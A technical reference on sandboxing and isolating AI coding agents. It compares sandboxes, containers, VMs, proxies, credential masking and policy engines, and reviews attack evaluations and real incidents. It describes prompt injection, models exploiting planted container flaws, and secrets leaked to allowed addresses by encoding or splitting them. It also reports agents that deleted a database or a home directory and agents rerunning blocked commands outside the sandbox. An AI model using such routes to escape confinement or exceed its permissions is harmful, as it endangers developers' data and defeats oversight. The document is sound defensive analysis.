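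The most general fix is to confine the helper programs too. If hooks, Python searches and Git scans run under the same restrictions as the agent's own commands, an attacker gains little when a malicious project file is executed, whoever wrote the file. This would limit GitSpawn as well as most of Pillar's findings. Vendors would also need to know which of their features run outside the sandbox. Zed discloses that its sandbox covers only the terminal and web-fetching tools, and that the agent's other tools rely on permissions and project trust.

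Helpers will be hard to confine for the same reason agents are. Cursor says that even basic test and build commands often need unexpected privileges, and that a simple sandbox would break the agent's work. Moving the agent into a virtual machine avoids some of these conflicts, but does not by itself stop the agent's files from reaching programs outside it. If the developer opens the same project folder in an editor on the host, programs there will still read, and may run, what the agent wrote.

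## What does runtime isolation consist of, and what does it cost?

A virtual machine is one of several ways to isolate an agent. These methods differ mainly in how much the agent still shares with the rest of the computer, and above all whether it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls every program's access to files, memory and devices. The effort ratings in the table come from Anthropic and apply to Claude Code.

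| Form of isolation | What enforces it | What it leaves exposed | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | The host's kernel | The kernel, and every tool that runs outside the sandbox | Minimal on a Mac, low on Linux |
| Sandbox around the whole agent program | The host's kernel | The kernel | Low |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any folder the container shares with the host | Medium to high |
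| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several | The hypervisor, and any shared folder | High |
| Vendor's cloud | The vendor's virtual machines or containers | The code and accounts that the user connects | None |

### Operating-system sandboxes

On a Mac, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, a sandbox that comes with macOS. The agent program starts each command under a profile, and the kernel checks every file or connection the command tries to open. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose Seatbelt. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, although Chrome still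 relies on it.

On Linux, vendors have to combine separate mechanisms to isolate an agent. Landlock restricts which files a process can open. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, but can't easily filter them by the file they concern. Cursor therefore uses seccomp to block dangerous types of system calls and Landlock to protect files. Claude Code and Codex use Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system. Codex adds seccomp by default, while Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks local sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate.

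Two gaps remain no matter how well a vendor writes the sandbox rules. First, sandboxed code still makes requests to the host's kernel, and NVIDIA points out that agents run arbitrary code by design, so an attacker can use that code to exploit a kernel flaw. Second, a sandbox may cover only some of what an agent runs. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but its file and web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic notes that a sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the agent's own file-reading tool, so a user who wants to hide a password file also needs a permission rule.

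Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime, still a research preview, that puts all of Claude Code inside the same kind of boundary. To protect sensitive files on a Mac, the kernel checks each write as it happens, but on Linux the runtime lists the protected files once, at launch, so the list does not cover a Git repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended session on Linux created.

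### Containers and the runc flaw

A container packages a program with its own files, libraries and network settings. From the inside it looks like a separate computer, but its processes run on the host's kernel, which keeps them apart from the rest of the system.

A small mistake can undo that separation. CVE-2024-21626, one of a group of flaws called "Leaky Vessels", affected runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers. Rashidi describes the fault as a leaked file descriptor. A file descriptor is a number that a process uses to refer to a file or folder the kernel has already opened for it. While setting up a container, runc left open a descriptor for a folder on the host. A maliciously built container could use that descriptor to reach the host's files.

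The mistake was in runc, but it mattered because the container and the host shared one kernel. The descriptor was a valid reference to a folder on the host, and the kernel that had issued it also handled the container's requests. In a virtual machine, the descriptor number would not have referred to that folder, because the guest has its own kernel. The runc developers have since fixed the flaw, but other errors in a container runtime or the kernel could have the same effect.

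An agent may also be able to find such errors without an attacker's help. Rashidi cites SandboxEscapeBench, which planted known weaknesses in containers, including bad configurations and kernel flaws, and found that capable models could locate and exploit them. Because the weaknesses were planted, the result doesn't show that models can escape a well-maintained container.

Some containers use gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most requests before they reach the host's kernel. Anthropic uses it for the Claude.ai website. NVIDIA prefers it to a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

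A container also protects only what is outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a developer turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

### Virtual machines and hosted agents

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who compromises that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start faster because they leave out most of the hardware a full one emulates. Docker's sandbox product gives each agent a microVM with its own Docker service. The agent can build and run containers there without access to the host's Docker service, through which agents had escaped three command sandboxes.

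A project folder shared with the host remains a weak point because programs on the host may run what the agent wrote. Docker warns that Git hooks are easy to miss because they do not appear in Git's list of changes. It offers a mode in which the agent works on a separate clone.

Some agents run in a vendor's cloud instead of on the developer's computer. Claude Code's cloud sessions each run in a virtual machine, Codex's cloud tasks run in containers that OpenAI manages, and Cursor gives each cloud agent a dedicated machine. These agents cannot delete the developer's home directory because they have no connection to it, but they can still damage whatever the developer has connected, such as a code repository or a cloud account. No form of isolation keeps the code from the company that supplies the model, because the agent program sends that company the files the agent reads.

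### What a sandbox needs around it

#### Filtered network traffic

Anthropic regards both file and network restrictions as necessary in a sandbox, because each can be undermined without the other. An agent with open network access can send out everything it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can change a start-up file to gain network access.

In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested host name against an allowlist. The list starts empty, and the user or the classifier must approve each new name. Traffic that does not use TCP, the web's usual connection type, cannot leave the sandbox. That includes ordinary DNS lookups, so this design should also prevent the kind of leak that AWS had to fix in Amazon Q.

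The proxy checks the hostname a program requests but, by default, cannot inspect the encrypted connection. Anthropic says code in the sandbox may be able to request a permitted name and reach a different host behind it. Data can also leak through a permitted site. Anyone can upload to GitHub, so an agent allowed to connect to github.com could send a company's code to a stranger's account there. Docker gives a similar warning about its own default allowlist, in which one Google wildcard covers many services an agent doesn't need.

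A shorter list reduces this risk, and some tasks need no list. Codex in the cloud, for example, downloads the project's libraries during a setup phase with network access. The agent then works offline unless the user has allowed network access.

#### Secrets supplied at the point of use

Keeping a password out of the sandbox is difficult when tests or tools need it to work. Claude Code's answer is masking:

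1. The user names a credential and the hosts that may receive it.
2. A sandboxed command finds a meaningless placeholder where the credential would be.
3. When the command sends a request to one of those hosts, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value.

A malicious library that copies the credential gets only the placeholder. But the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real credential, and decryption requires an experimental setting. On a Mac, Claude Code cannot mask credential files and blocks access to them instead, so tools that depend on those files stop working. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials, so any secret the user forgets to name remains readable.

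Codex takes a simpler approach in the cloud, where it removes the user's secrets after setup and before the agent starts. This protects the secrets better but rules out tests that log in to an outside service.

Masking prevents credential theft but not misuse. A command that holds a placeholder for a database key can still send the database a request to delete every record, and the proxy will attach the real key to that request. Preventing this requires restricting the key's permissions.

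#### Credentials that expire

NVIDIA recommends a broker, a separate service that holds the permanent credentials and issues temporary ones on demand. Rashidi describes a more precise version called PORTICO, which gives an agent a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. An agent that needed to read a customer database to diagnose a fault would lose that access before it began editing code. This limits the permissions available to an injected instruction that the agent reads later in the session.

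#### Snapshots and disposable machines

A sandbox can take snapshots, as YoloFS does, but copying everything each time would be slow. DeltaBox, another system in Rashidi's survey, records only what has changed since the last snapshot and can save or restore a state in under ten milliseconds. A second design treats each action as a transaction that either completes or changes nothing. Its developers report that, in a test they chose themselves, it intercepted every high-risk command and reversed every one they tried to undo.

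Rollback restores only what the snapshot contains. It can bring back a deleted source file, but it cannot recall an email, unpublish a package that people have installed, or restore a record in a database on another computer.

NVIDIA also advises replacing sandboxes regularly, because a long-lived sandbox collects passwords, downloaded code and files from earlier projects, all of which an attacker could later use. It suggests creating a new container for each task or, for virtual machines, rebuilding from scratch about once a week.

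### A policy for one task

The task from the start of this reference, to fix a bug, run the tests and open a pull request, needs surprisingly little access. A policy for it could look like this:

| Kind of access | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Readable files | A fresh copy of the project without its secrets files, and the programs needed to build and test it. Nothing from the home directory |
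| Writable files | Source code and tests in that copy, and a temporary folder. No Git hooks or Git settings, editor settings, agent settings or build definitions |
| Network addresses | The package registry during setup. While the agent works, only the service that runs its model. At the end, the code host, through a proxy |
| Credentials | None in the sandbox. A proxy holds a token that can update one new branch and open one pull request, and the token expires when the task ends |
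| Actions held for a person | Adding a library, contacting a new address, changing a build definition, running anything outside the sandbox, and merging the change |

Current products support most of these rules. Claude Code can block access to the home directory while allowing access to the project within it. According to OpenAI, a settings profile in Codex can make chosen files unreadable while still letting the agent work on the rest. Since October 2026, Cursor has had a mode that limits reading to the workspace. The credential rule is harder to apply on a developer's own computer because it needs a proxy that distinguishes between branches, like the one in Anthropic's cloud.

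The rule about Git also needs care, because committing a change writes to Git's folder. Codex makes that whole folder read-only, so the commit has to run outside the sandbox, with approval. Claude Code protects only the hooks and settings in the folder, so the agent can commit without leaving the sandbox.

#### If the model follows an attacker

Suppose the bug report contains an injected instruction and the model obeys it completely, as the National Cyber Security Centre's David C advises designers to assume.

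If an isolated agent looks for SSH keys, it finds none because the home directory is not in its environment. If it tries to send the source code to an attacker's server, the proxy blocks the address. If it deletes the project, it damages only a copy, which the developer can discard. The same limits apply to any malicious library the tests load, so the library can spoil the test results but cannot reach the developer's other files.

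Several kinds of harm are still possible:

- The agent can write bad code, which only a reviewer or an independent test would catch.
- The pull request can carry data. In a public project anyone can read it, so whatever the agent could read, it can publish. That is why the policy removes secrets files from the copy.
- The new code will run elsewhere. A pull request often starts an automated build, which runs the agent's tests on another machine, perhaps with credentials of its own. The policy protects the developer's computer and has no effect on that machine, so builds of unreviewed branches should hold no secrets.
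- A person may approve a held action without reading it, although the policy makes such questions rarer.

The policy also depends on someone having chosen the libraries before the agent reads the bug report. If the fix needs a new library, the agent has to ask for network access after reading a stranger's text, so that request deserves more attention than most.

### What the products do by default

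Few developers will write such a policy, so the default settings determine how most agents run. The table describes local use, based on the vendors' documentation as of June 2026 for Codex, September for Google's Antigravity CLI, October for Claude Code and November for Cursor.

| Product | Shell commands by default | Network access for those commands | Confined without user action? |
|---|---|---|---|
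| Claude Code | Run outside a sandbox, subject to permission checks | Unrestricted by any sandbox | No |
| Codex | Run in a sandbox that can write only to the workspace and temporary folders | Off | Yes |
| Cursor | Run in a sandbox where possible; a classifier reviews the rest | A built-in list of addresses | Yes, for most commands |
| Antigravity CLI | Run outside a sandbox after the user approves them | Unrestricted by any sandbox | No |

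Antigravity is Google's current agent for individual users. Gemini CLI stopped working for consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, which directs account owners to Antigravity. The settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows sandbox mode turned off. By default, the CLI asks before running each command.

The default security setting is less clear for the desktop products in the same family. Google lets users choose a security preset for each project. In the forum thread *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a user complains that a fresh installation of the Antigravity editor was set to full access. That conflicts with the account given in the dispute over Pillar's findings, which described Secure Mode as the default. The two accounts may describe different versions or products,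 and one user's report is weak evidence.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox takes one command, but the result may be weaker than a user expects. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can retry it outside the sandbox with approval from the user in manual mode or from the classifier in auto mode. If the user has bypassed the permission checks, the retry needs no approval, and sandboxed commands can also reach addresses that are not on the list of allowed addresses. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these checks bypassed. In those sessions, a misled model could leave the sandbox, so the sandbox provides little isolation unless the user also turns on strict settings that forbid the retry and lock the address list.

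Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox if a classifier allows it. Cursor has recommended this mode as the default since May 29, 2026. Its Run Everything mode has neither a sandbox nor a classifier. In Codex, the user or the automatic reviewer decides whether to allow the rerun.

#### What sandboxed commands can still read

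The sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor restrict writing much more tightly than reading. By default, a sandboxed command in either product can read nearly every file on the computer. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that the folder of SSH keys is always readable in this mode. Cursor's default list of allowed network addresses has dozens of entries, including GitHub and a wildcard for Google's online services.

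Together, these defaults could let a misled agent read a key and send it to an account on one of those services without leaving the sandbox. By default, Codex gives shell commands no network access, so they can't send the key this way even where they can read it.

NVIDIA's red team says it is mandatory to block access to unknown network addresses, writes outside the workspace, and writes to agent configuration files anywhere. This is one company's advice, not a standard, but it is useful for comparing agents. Codex's defaults come closest to following it, since they restrict network access and writes outside the workspace and protect Codex's own settings folders in the project. Cursor protects its main settings files but leaves the folders for rules, commands and skills writable. NVIDIA would protect those too, because instructions that an agent writes there can influence its later sessions.

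Companies can impose stricter settings on their staff. OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex in a sandbox. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks known bad ones and requires approval for the rest. Anthropic lets administrators require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it and override project settings that would loosen it.

### What isolation costs

#### Prompts

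Isolation can also save users time by interrupting them less often. Anthropic reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The two figures don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better, because one counts prompts, the other counts stops, and the users and their tasks differed. Both figures come from companies promoting a new feature, and neither company says how it made the comparison. Still, both show fewer interruptions with a sandbox. A sandbox with no network access will still interrupt often if the project keeps needing downloads, and Betts and colleagues say that internet access is the most common reason their agents ask for approval.

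#### Delay

Vendors have published few measurements of the delay that isolation adds. DeltaBox's restore time of a few milliseconds is too short for a user to notice. IsolateGPT, which separates the apps connected to an AI assistant, added less than 30% to the time taken by most of the queries its developers tested, but an assistant's apps are not much like a coding agent's commands.

Cursor found the start-up delay and memory use of virtual machines unacceptable on a Mac, while NVIDIA considers the overhead often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Neither gives a figure, and both could be right, because the overhead depends on how often a machine starts. If a machine takes ten seconds to start and a task takes twenty minutes, starting one machine for the whole task adds less than 1% to the time, while starting a new one for each of 100 commands adds nearly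 17 minutes.

Lighter sandboxes also cause delays. Before running a command on Linux, Cursor has to find every file the user wants hidden and cover it with an unreadable copy. Betts and colleagues call this the slowest part of their Linux sandbox. The delay is presumably longest in large projects with many hidden files.

#### Broken workflows

Developers' tools expect free access to the computer, and some fail without it. Anthropic lists these problems with Claude Code's sandbox:

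- Docker does not work inside it;
- most database programs cannot connect, even to a permitted address, because they do not use the proxy;
- on a Mac, Git cannot reach a code host over SSH, and several cloud tools cannot verify secure connections;
- the test program Jest can hang unless the user turns off one of its helpers;
- on Linux, a command cannot directly reach a test server or database that is already running on the same computer.

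The last problem affects the bug-fixing task because many test suites need a database. The developer could start a temporary one inside the sandbox, which is also safer than connecting to a shared one. Otherwise, developers usually run the command outside the sandbox.

Agents also need to know what restrictions they are under. In Cursor's tests, agents kept repeating a blocked command without changing anything. They recovered much better once the error message explained which restriction had caused the failure and, in some cases, suggested asking for more access. The same message could prompt a misled agent to ask for access, so someone other than the agent has to decide whether to grant it.

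#### Set-up effort

Even the easiest sandboxes can take some work to set up, depending on the operating system. Claude Code's sandbox needs no extra software on a Mac. On Linux it needs two packages, and Ubuntu 24.04 and later may also require a change to the system's security settings. It does not run directly on Windows. Cursor runs the Linux version of its sandbox on Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, while Codex has a native Windows sandbox.

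Containers and virtual machines take longer to prepare, because someone has to install the project's tools, decide which folders to share and maintain the list of addresses. A team can share one configuration so that developers don't each have to repeat this work. By February 2026, after a gradual three-month rollout, about a third of requests on supported systems ran in Cursor's sandbox.

#### The exceptions that users add

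When a sandbox breaks a tool, users tend to make an exception for it, which can weaken security more than they realise. Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside Claude Code's sandbox if a project needs them, but warns that these commands follow instructions in a project file, which the agent can edit. An agent could therefore edit the file inside the sandbox, and Docker would carry out the changed instructions outside it with the user's full access. Keeping the exception narrow and asking the user before each use limits this risk, but brings back the interruptions the sandbox had removed.

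Antigravity's users faced a similar choice. Its sandbox denied access to any file that Git was told to ignore. Developers often keep secrets in such files, but the ignore list usually also covers Python environments and downloaded JavaScript libraries. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user reports that the agent could no longer start the project's own copy of Python. The user's first workaround was to disable the ignore list between saves, which restored access to the tools and to any secrets the list had covered.

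## Which attacks would isolation have stopped?

Companies that suffer a breach rarely rerun the attack with another boundary in place, so showing what isolation would have changed requires controlled tests. Commey, who traced many flaws in coding agents to checks that approve a name instead of the object it refers to, built an isolation system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) and compared it with simpler protections on 74 attacks.

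### How Zero-Trust Agent Cells work

ZTAC is designed to defend against an attacker who already controls both the model and the agent program. It runs both in a "cell", a sandbox where they cannot open the project's files, start other programs or connect to the network. They can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that acts for them.

Suppose the agent asks to read a file called config.txt, which is really a link to the project's secrets file. The broker handles the request in steps:

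1. It checks the request's digital signature, so that one agent cannot pose as another, and rejects repeated requests.
2. It resolves the request to an object. In this case it follows the link, finds the secrets file and notes the number that identifies that file on the disk.
3. It decides on that object. The policy can allow a request, refuse it or require a person's approval. Files that probably hold credentials need approval, so the broker shows the reviewer the secrets file's real name.
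4. It checks again at the moment of use. It opens the folders on the path one at a time, refuses any link it meets and stops if it reaches a different file from the one it authorised.
5. It writes a signed log entry before it acts and another afterwards.

Commands and web requests go through similar steps. The broker runs any program it starts, such as a test suite, in a second sandbox with file rules generated from the same policy. That program has no network access and cannot start other programs. Each approval covers one use of the reviewed request on the reviewed object and expires after ten minutes.

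### Results on 74 attacks

Commey scripted the attacks and ran all of them under each configuration. Software then checked whether each attack had succeeded, for example by looking for a planted secret in an outside server's log. The allowlist limited the agent to certain Git commands, web hosts and file paths. The command sandbox, modeled on those in current products, let commands read any file but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and it blocked network access.

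| Configuration | Succeeded | Held for review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 (89.2%) | 0 | 8 (10.8%) |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 (75.7%) | 0 | 18 (24.3%) |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 (16.2%) | 13 (17.6%) | 49 (66.2%) |
| Full ZTAC | 2 (2.7%) | 14 (18.9%) | 58 (78.4%) |

Adding a command sandbox to the allowlist stopped only ten more attacks. All eight attacks that planted a file for a program outside the sandbox still succeeded. Pillar found the same weakness in real products.

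The comparison somewhat disadvantages the command sandbox. The sandbox had no defence against 21 of the attacks, in which the attacker forges or replays requests, misuses approvals or has the agent program act without making a tool request. It was also configured without approval prompts, which real products have. Of the other 53 attacks, 35 (66.0%) succeeded against the sandbox and 2 (3.8%) against ZTAC, a gap too large for these choices to explain fully.

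Whether the 14 held attacks succeed depends on a person's answer. When Commey removed the approval stage, 20 attacks succeeded (27.0%), which shows roughly what would happen if a reviewer approved everything. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. ZTAC's reviewers would see the real target of each request, which ought to help, but the evaluation used a simulated reviewer.

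#### Ten replayed flaws

Ten of the attacks recreate flaws that researchers had disclosed in real agents. The allowlist alone stopped none of them.

| Flaw | With the command sandbox | With ZTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "read-only" commands that could write files or run code | Stopped | Blocked |
| Codex: a Git viewing command that could write settings | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Copilot CLI: a nested Git repository | Stopped | Held for review |
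| GitSpawn: hostile Git settings, in seven agents | Stopped | Blocked |
| Cursor: Git data in an unexpected folder | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Cursor: a replaced copy of Python | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Cursor: a hook in the project | Succeeded | Held for review |
| Antigravity: project settings that act as code | Succeeded | Held for review |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI: a privileged local service | Stopped | Blocked |
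| GhostApproval: a write through a link, in six agents | Succeeded | Blocked |

Two of the sandbox's successes are misleading. The sandbox always blocked connections to local services, whereas the real Docker attack worked on computers where the user had turned on network access. In GitSpawn, the agent programs ran Git themselves at start-up, but Commey ran Git inside the sandbox. The replays reproduce how each flaw works but do not test the affected products.

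### Which defences mattered

Commey also removed ZTAC's defences one at a time and counted the additional attacks that succeeded.

| Defence removed | Additional successes |
|---|---|
| Approval stage | 18 |
| Cell around the agent program | 10 |
| File rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
| Classifying the resolved file instead of the requested name | 5 |
| Request signatures | 3 |
| Strict matching of network addresses | 3 |
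| Rejection of repeated requests | 2 |
| Scanning whole web requests for secrets | 2 |
| Tying approvals to the reviewed object | 2 |
| The entire sandbox for started programs | 2 |
| Special restrictions on Git | 1 |

Removing the file rules did more harm than removing the entire sandbox, because ZTAC does not run Python without the sandbox. This blocks many attacks, but also a good deal of ordinary work.

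Some defences duplicate each other, so a defence can matter even if removing it alone has little effect. Removing the Git restrictions and the sandbox together let five more attacks through. Removing either the folder-by-folder check or the ban on starting new processes made no difference. When both were removed, an attack that swapped a folder for a link after it was checked but before it was used succeeded in all ten trials.

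### What ZTAC costs

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations (93.5%) and asked for approval eight times. It failed to start another program from a script, create a Python virtual environment, or read the secrets file through Python. ZTAC completed only 4 of 7 longer workflows (57.1%), where one refused step ends the work. The allowlist and the command sandbox completed every operation and workflow.

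ZTAC's ban on starting new processes is its most serious limit for a coding agent, because many build tools and test suites need to start them. ZTAC could not finish a build that started a second program. Commey suggests that a Linux version could safely relax the ban, because Linux can guarantee that every program a request started has ended, but has not built one.

The delays are small by comparison. A request that did nothing took a median of 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request. The programs in the test took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it. At 4 milliseconds each, a thousand requests would add four seconds to a task. However, the broker handles one request at a time, so one agent's long test run would delay any other agents that share the broker.

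### How much the evaluation proves

Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence. While building the attack suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC and fixed them before the final evaluation, so the final score partly measures how well the system stops attacks its author had already thought of. Seven of the eight flaws were further confusions between a name and an object. Commey deserves credit for listing the flaws, but they suggest that an outsider would find more. The 2.7% is a share of one collection of attacks and does not measure the chance of a break-in.

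The prototype runs only on macOS, and the tests used one small Python project and scripted requests instead of a commercial agent. The design also assumes that the kernel and its sandbox work correctly. A flaw in either, like the one in the container program runc, could defeat the design, and the evaluation excludes attacks that exploit such flaws.

One important part of ZTAC's policy still depends on a list of the files that editors, Git and other agents are known to run. The rules check for the files that make a folder dangerous, rather than for the folder's usual name, so renaming the folder does not get around them. But if a developer tool runs some other kind of file, the policy will not cover it until somebody notices and adds it.

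#### Secrets sent to an allowed address

Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret to an address on the allowed list. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but one attack encoded the key and the other split it between two requests. No pattern scanner can catch every encoding. Commey sees two solutions: track where secret data goes after the agent reads it, or never give the same agent both secrets and a way to send data out.

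Claude Code versions before 2.1.163 had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-54316. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that an attacker could send data out of the agent's environment through a web address that Claude Code approved in advance on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. The flaw appears to be one of several that the security firm Novee presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Underhill's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Novee found its flaws in the vendors' own repositories under default settings, and that a single GitHub issue could start an attack.

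### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport instead checks whether a policy permits each tool call. The passport is a signed document that lists what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment or a set of approved recipients. Before making a tool call, the agent program sends it to a policy engine, which checks the call against the passport and allows or refuses it without using a model. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision.

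The best-known result comes from a public game in which players tried to talk a banking agent into transferring money. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) at the first level and in none of 879 at the last, where a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. The passport was in use at both levels, but it allowed payments to anyone at the first and no payments at all at the last. Rashidi accurately summarises this as a fall from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy, though readers could easily mistake it for a test with and without the passport. The zero shows that the engine enforced its policy, but not that it could separate good payments from bad ones. The players also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

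A later paper has a much fairer comparison. For *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), the game's 4,371 attacks ran again on 14 models, with and without the policy check. At the three levels where only certain recipients were allowed, the results were:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |
| Runs with a payment to an allowed recipient | 28,380 | 25,370 |

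The improvement is far smaller than 74.6 percentage points, because the models seldom paid a forbidden recipient even without the check. But the result is better evidence, because the check stopped those payments while allowing thousands of others. Since the 140 failures came from only 24 of 790 game sessions, Uchibeke counts by session and puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at 0.38%.

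In 112 of the 140 failures, the attacker inserted a fake message stating that the bank's verification tool had approved the recipient. Seven of the models treated the message as genuine. It had no effect on the policy engine, which doesn't read the conversation and only compares the actual recipient with the list.

This result is hard to apply to coding agents, and Uchibeke says it is not evidence about running code or stealing data. A payment has an amount and a recipient that a rule can check. But a request to run a test suite looks the same whether or not the tests are harmless, and the programs that the tests start never pass through the policy engine. An attacker can also cause harm by combining permitted actions, such as many small payments that each stay under the limit.

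The passport also works only if the agent program consults the engine every time and follows its decision. The false Claude Code extension shows why that matters, since an attacker who replaces the agent program can skip that check. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the passport, acknowledges this assumption and recommends combining the passport with a sandbox.

### The incidents, boundary by boundary

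Nobody has rerun the main incidents of 2025 and 2026 with each boundary in place, so the judgements below are inferences from the public accounts. They assume that each boundary works as intended:

- File limits confine the agent's commands to a copy of the project, without secrets, and stop them from changing settings files.
- Network limits let those commands reach only a short list of addresses.
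- Narrower credentials allow only what each job needs. This includes the credentials of the companies that publish the software.
- Editor confinement puts the editor, its extensions and the agent program in a virtual machine with the same file and network limits.

"Prevented" means that the main harm, or the harm the attacker intended, would not have happened.

| Incident | File limits | Network limits | Narrower credentials | Editor confinement | Reason |
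|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q's malicious prompt | No difference | No difference | Prevented | Reduced | A build token without write access would have kept the prompt out. Code inside the extension could have bypassed limits on the agent's commands |
| False Claude Code extension | No difference | No difference | Reduced | Reduced | The extension ran outside any command sandbox. Confinement could have blocked remote access, but not changes to the project |
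| JetBrains plugins | No difference | No difference | Reduced | Prevented | The plugins sent the keys themselves, so only a filter around the editor would have covered them. A spending limit would have made the keys less valuable |
| Nx malware | Reduced | No difference | Prevented | Reduced | A read-only workflow token would have blocked the release. Most of the theft did not involve an agent |
| False Cline release | No difference | Prevented | Prevented | No difference | If the attacker used the triage agent, blocking its access to the shared cache would have stopped the attack. So would a token for nightly versions only |
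| False Bitwarden package | No difference | No difference | Prevented | Reduced | By StepSecurity's account, accepting releases from only one protected branch would have stopped it |
| METR's stolen key | Reduced | No difference | Reduced | No difference | An agent that could not read its key could not have revealed it. A spending limit would have capped the theft |
| Instruction file in Downloads | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | The agent might still have installed the package from a permitted registry, but the package would have found less to steal |
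| Replit's deleted database | No difference | Prevented | Prevented | No difference | The agent needed both a connection to the live database and the right to change it |
| Deleted home directory | Prevented | No difference | No difference | Prevented | The command needed only permission to delete files outside the project |
| Cost Explorer outage | No difference | No difference | Prevented | No difference | If Kiro deleted the environment, a role without that right would have stopped it. The job itself needed the cloud connection |

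Narrower credentials would have prevented six of the eleven incidents, while limiting which files the agent's commands could access would have prevented only one. Several attackers got into the software before it reached the developer, so a sandbox on the developer's computer could not have prevented the breach itself.

The column for editor confinement is the most speculative. An editor needs to reach many addresses for extensions, updates and models, and users allow more when something breaks. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) identifies the fake extension's remote connection as a reverse SSH tunnel, which starts on the victim's computer. A strict list of allowed outgoing addresses would block it, but one with a broad exception for cloud servers might not.

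The Cline case also shows that running an agent on a disposable machine is not enough to contain an attack. Cline notes that its triage agent already ran in a temporary environment, but an attacker could still get out through the shared cache.

The same reasoning applies to the disclosed vulnerabilities, which nobody is known to have used against real victims.

| Vulnerability | File limits | Network limits | Narrower credentials | Editor confinement | Reason |
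|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that changed their own settings | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | The attack needed a write to a settings file |
| Amazon Q's leak through name lookups | Reduced | Prevented | No difference | Prevented | A filter that also covers name lookups would have closed the route |
| Gemini CLI's triage job | Prevented | Reduced | Prevented | No difference | The agent could read a credential file it did not need, and that credential opened the whole project |
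| Project files that Cursor ran outside its sandbox | Prevented | No difference | Reduced | Reduced | The agent had to write a file that another program would run. In a virtual machine, that program could do less harm |
| Claude Code's leak through an approved address | Reduced | No difference | Reduced | No difference | The address was already on the list, so only having fewer secrets to send would have helped |

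File limits look much more effective here, preventing three of the five flaws. Researchers search for ways through an agent's boundaries, so these flaws involve the agent's own actions more often than the incidents do.

### Harm within the permitted limits

None of the four boundaries would stop an agent from writing harmful code that a person later merges, because the agent's task requires it to edit the code and propose the change. Even before a merge, a test or build file the agent edited can run when the developer next builds the project. Commey accepts that no file rule can determine whether such an edit is harmful and that only a review of the change can.

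Injected instructions can also spread through permitted edits. Fu and colleagues showed that a misled agent could copy an attacker's text into a project file, where it influenced a new agent that had had no contact with the attacker. PointGuard AI describes a similar demonstration against Codex, in which the first run copied text from a GitHub issue into the project's instruction file and the second run treated it as authoritative. Making instruction files read-only would stop the Codex version, but an agent could still put the same text in ordinary documentation, which agents also read.

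An attacker can waste a victim's money without crossing any boundary. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues returned error messages that kept agents repeating the same debugging steps, and the agents used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task needed. File or network limits would not have blocked these steps, because each was something a debugging agent is supposed to do. A cap on spending or steps would have ended the loop.
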